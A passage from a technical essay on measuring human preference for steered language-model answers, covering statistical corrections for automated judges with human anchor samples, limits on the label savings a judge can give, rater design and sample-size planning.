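Two judges that disagree on 38% of pairs can't have an average accuracy above 81%. For the judges that favor longer responses, who disagree on 16%, the limit is 92%, far above their real accuracy of 70%. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of half the disagreement rate, which is 19% for the first two judges and 8% for the ones that favor longer responses. The lower limit is zero for two judges that agree on every pair, because they could both be wrong on all of them.

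## How many human judgements are enough

A few human comparisons can answer questions that agreement between judges cannot. In the two-worlds argument, the win rate is either 70% or 30%, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which. If 25 randomly chosen people each compare one random pair of answers, the majority choice identifies the correct win rate about 98% of the time.

Real differences are usually small, and smaller differences take more human judgements to measure. With 95% confidence, measuring a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 comparisons, and to within 2 points about 2,400. An anchor sample, a small random set of human judgements used to correct an automatic score, can reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on how well the score predicts people's choices.

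### Correcting a judge with an anchor sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to make the correction. A judge compares a large number $N$ of answer pairs. On $n$ other pairs, both the judge and people make a choice. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge picks the steered answer and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be the same for the person. The estimated win rate is

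$$\hat W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

The first term is the judge's win rate on the large set, and the second is the average gap between human judgements and the judge's on the anchor sample. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose a judge picks the steered answer in 72% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 further pairs, the judge picks it 71% of the time and people pick it 58%. The judge's rate on those 200 pairs is 13 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected win rate is $72 + (58 - 71) = 59\%$.

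The 95% interval is

$$\hat W \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n} + \frac{\bar J(1-\bar J)}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the share of labelled pairs on which the judge and the person disagree, $g$ is the gap between their win rates on those pairs, and $\bar J$ is the judge's win rate on the large set. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, $d - g^2$ is $0.25 - 0.13^2 = 0.233$. For the 200 human choices alone, the corresponding figure is $0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.244$. The two are almost equal, so the 10,000 extra verdicts barely narrow the interval.

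*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a refinement that gives an unreliable judge less influence. It averages the corrected estimate with the plain human average, using the weight that minimises the variance, which in the example is about 0.52 on the corrected estimate. The table compares the results and adds a judge that disagrees with people on only 10% of pairs and errs equally often in both directions. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision on their own.

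| Estimate | Win rate | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 72.0% | 71.1% to 72.9% | none, because the bias remains |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 58.0% | 51.2% to 64.8% | 200 |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement | 59.0% | 52.3% to 65.7% | 205 |
| Corrected and weighted, 25% disagreement | 58.5% | 52.5% to 64.5% | 259 |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 58.0% | 53.5% to 62.5% | 465 |
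| Corrected and weighted, 10% disagreement | 58.0% | 53.8% to 62.2% | 525 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the human result. With the more accurate judge, the plain correction makes each human label as informative as 2.3 labels used without it, and this figure would approach 2.4 with unlimited unlabelled pairs.

The more accurate judge helps because it disagrees with people less often, not because it is unbiased. If all of its disagreements favoured the steered answer, the judge would overstate the win rate by 10 points, but $d - g^2$ would fall slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. Errors that vary unpredictably from pair to pair widen the interval, whereas a constant bias is easy to subtract.

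When the win rate is near 50%, the plain correction helps only if the judge agrees with people on more than about three quarters of pairs. Some of the judges described earlier would fall short of that. The outside models that Chen, Wang and colleagues used agreed with people on 74% of comparisons, and the model trained on ICM's labels matched the majority vote on 68%. With judges like these, a developer would need the weighted correction to gain anything.

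The correction is valid however the judge works, so a developer can use the steered model's own verdicts without trusting them. It does require that the labelled and unlabelled pairs come from the same distribution and that the developer fixed the judge without looking at the labels. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions to match the 200 human choices can no longer rely on the interval. The developer also cannot reuse the 13-point correction for another steering vector, because that vector may change the answers in a way that produces a different bias.

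In a related approach, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and can let them vary across kinds of output. In the example, the judge picks the steered answer in 90% of the pairs where people prefer it and in 45% of the others. The simplest calculation with those rates gives $(0.72 - 0.45)/(0.90 - 0.45) = 60\%$, close to the 59% above.

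### How many labels a judge can save

Even unlimited verdicts from a judge have limited value. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with a random anchor sample and yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method that treats the scores as a black box can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. The table shows this limit for a judge that errs equally often in both directions, when people prefer the steered answer half the time.

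| Judge agrees with people on | Greatest value of 200 human labels |
|---|---|
| 68% of pairs | 230 labels |
| 74% of pairs | 260 labels |
| 80% of pairs | 313 labels |
| 90% of pairs | 556 labels |
| 95% of pairs | 1,053 labels |

Their best-known result is about judges no better than the model they evaluate. Let $b$ be the model's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and let $A$ be the share of its answers on which the judge's verdict is right. If $0.5 \le A \le b$, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

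A judge that approved every answer would be right as often as the model. The condition $A \le b$ therefore covers every judge that is no more accurate than blanket approval. On an exam where the model gets 90% of the answers right, the limit would apply to a judge with 88% accuracy. The limit is higher for better judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three quarters of the labels.

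A model that assesses itself by using its own answers as the answer key marks every answer correct, and a constant score doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. A model that rechecks its answers can reduce that number, but by no more than half unless its verdicts are right more often than its answers. Dorner and colleagues therefore expect larger reductions where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

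In a preference comparison, $b$ is the steered model's win rate, which is a poor measure of the model's ability to judge. At a win rate of 58%, the twofold limit applies only to judges that agree with people on at most 58% of pairs. Both judges in the worked example exceed that, so only the general limit applies to them, and the more accurate one could make each label worth 2.7 labels. At 58% agreement, a judge with balanced errors would add only about 3% to the value of the labels. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large savings in labels when a model judges its own steered answers, but substantial savings require its choices to correlate strongly with people's. None of the steering studies described earlier measured that correlation for a model comparing its own steered and unsteered answers.

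Measured savings have been modest. Using GPT-4's verdicts and expert choices from MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit on savings stayed below a factor of two for all six models, though it came close for some. On MMLU, where they used one model's answers to grade another's, the limit exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also report that earlier studies of such corrections rarely found gains above 50%. Replacing a yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability helped consistently on MMLU, so developers should record these probabilities when available. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and the figures for newer judges could be higher.

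A judge's rate of agreement with people can be misleading on its own. Suppose people prefer the steered answer in 90% of pairs, and the judge picks it in a random 90%. They agree on 82% of pairs and the judge's win rate is correct, but their choices have zero correlation, so using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge with high agreement can also be biased. At 85% agreement, it can overstate or understate a win rate by up to 15 points, so it could misrank two steering vectors whose true win rates differ by almost 30 points.

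### What a human label measures

The correction moves the judge's estimate toward whatever the labels measure, so faults in the labels carry over to the result. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about prediction-powered inference in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and study one such fault in detail. Many rating tasks have more than one defensible answer. A rater who must choose "yes" or "no" picks one even when both seem reasonable, and people and models may make opposite choices. Raters could instead mark every option they find reasonable.

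Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to determine how many raters would have accepted several options, unless the list includes an option such as "maybe" for those raters to pick. This is another identifiability problem, but here the missing information is about people who did give labels.

An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. One of the human rating options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% would have, the usual measure of agreement selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions about which comments to suppress matched people's 55% of the time. Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time, which makes the selected judge 34% worse. The usual measure selects the best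 judge if the rate is 20% or lower, but the paper gives some evidence that 30% is plausible. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports that the selected judge can be up to 31% worse than the best one.

Forced choices can also reverse a preference result. Suppose 35% of raters prefer the steered answer, 25% prefer the original, and 40% find them equally good. If each tie counts as half a win, the steered answer's win rate is 55%. If the 40% have to choose and three quarters of them pick the longer original out of habit, the win rate is 45%. A "no preference" button removes this problem and is easy to add.

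In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the selection of judges more than any other change they tested. For estimating a win rate, a fixed budget usually goes further with one rating on each of many prompts. Let $v_b$ be the variance in preference between prompts and $v_w$ the variance between people on the same prompt. With $B$ judgements in total and $k$ people per prompt, the variance of the average is

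$$\frac{k\,v_b + v_w}{B}$$

which is smallest when $k = 1$. If $v_b$ is 0.05 and $v_w$ is 0.20, then 600 judgements spread over 200 prompts are worth only about 430 judgements on separate prompts. A second opinion on some pairs is still useful, because it shows how much people disagree.

The number of raters matters too. Ten people who each judge 60 pairs give 600 labels, but each person's habits affect 60 of them. If the correlation between two choices by the same person is 0.05, the 600 labels give about as much information as 150 labels from 150 different people. Giving the same ten raters more prompts would add little information about what a wider population prefers.

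The raters also have to resemble the users. Suppose half the users are specialists who prefer the steered answer 45% of the time, and the other half are casual users who prefer it 65% of the time. The true win rate is 55%, but a sample with 80% casual users gives 61%. Reweighting the two groups fixes this if the developer recorded each rater's group. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a checklist for evaluations that use judge models, cites evidence that such differences matter. In one study, annotators who knew about gang activity disagreed strongly with those who did not, and in another, annotators' demographics influenced their hate speech labels. Estimating the win rate for each group requires a sample from each, and if 200 labels are split equally among four groups, each group's margin of error is about 14 points.

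People may also choose an answer for its style. In MT-Bench, predictors that used only surface features matched 67% of the human votes. The win rate $W$ includes these choices, so a developer who wants to know which answer serves readers better needs a different test. Suppose a confident tone hides an error in 10% of the steered answers. Raters would reject all of these answers if they noticed the errors, but they miss the error in half of them and choose those answers. The measured win rate would then be 5 points higher than with careful raters, and hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't reduce the difference. Experts could check a random subset, and the developer could then use their judgements to correct the ordinary raters' choices in the same way as a judge's. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limits also apply to this correction.

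Small samples can also miss rare prompts. If 1% of prompts are about medicines, a random sample of 200 contains two of them on average and none 13% of the time. Even if the sample includes them, the overall win rate would fall by only half a percentage point if steering cut the win rate on those prompts from 50% to zero. Usami and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a judge with strict instructions on 485 pairs. The judge met their overall standard, but it picked the answer marked as better in only 58 of 154 pairs that tested precise instruction-following.

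The developer can correct for this by sampling important groups of prompts more heavily and weighting each group's result by its real frequency. If $w_k$ is the share of use in group $k$ and $\hat W_k$ is the group's estimated win rate, the overall estimate is $\sum_k w_k \hat W_k$. A judge can help find the rare prompts among thousands of unlabelled ones, as long as the developer knows each prompt's chance of selection. The developer should also report the result for medicines separately, because a win rate gives a mild preference the same weight as a dangerous answer.

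### A minimum design

A study that could support a claim about preference needs the following steps:

1. Choose the steering vector, layer and strength, and write the judge's instructions, before anyone collects the labels.
2. Draw prompts at random from the intended use, with extra prompts from rare groups that matter.
3. For each prompt, generate an unsteered answer and a steered one with the same settings. For some prompts, also generate a placebo answer, using a vector of the same size fitted to shuffled labels.
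4. Show raters the answers in random order, without saying how the developer made them, and include a "no preference" option.
5. Collect a number of judgements fixed in advance, and have the judge compare the same pairs as well as the large unlabelled set.
6. Report the win rate with its interval, the results for important groups, and who the raters were.

The placebo answers help show whether the preference ranking contributed anything. To test this, it is more efficient to have people compare steered answers directly with placebo answers than to have them compare each with the original and then compare the two win rates. The direct test has a margin of error of about 6 points with 300 comparisons, while the indirect test has a margin of about 8 points even with 300 comparisons for each win rate, or 600 in total.

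A few pairs of identical answers are worth adding because they could reveal human raters who click without reading or always favour the answer on the left. Usami and colleagues used such pairs to test judge models.

The number of labels needed depends on the smallest improvement that would matter to the developer. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of showing that the win rate differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The last two columns divide that number by 1.3 and 2.7, the greatest savings from the worked example.

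| True win rate | Human labels alone | With a judge that disagrees on 25% of pairs | With a judge that disagrees on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| 55% | 780 | 600 | 290 |
| 58% | 300 | 230 | 110 |
| 60% | 190 | 150 | 70 |

A few hundred labels are enough to detect a clear improvement, but not a difference of 2 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning studies that combine labels with predictions, but the developer doesn't know the judge's correlation with people before collecting labels. A pilot with 50 pairs would estimate a 75% agreement rate only to within about 12 points. It is safer to collect enough labels to answer the question without the judge, and treat any precision the judge adds as a bonus.

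Fixing the number of judgements in advance also prevents the common error of checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they pass the significance threshold. If people have no preference, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold raise the chance of a false finding to about 14%. Statistical methods for repeated checks can correct for this, but the developer has to choose one before looking at the labels.
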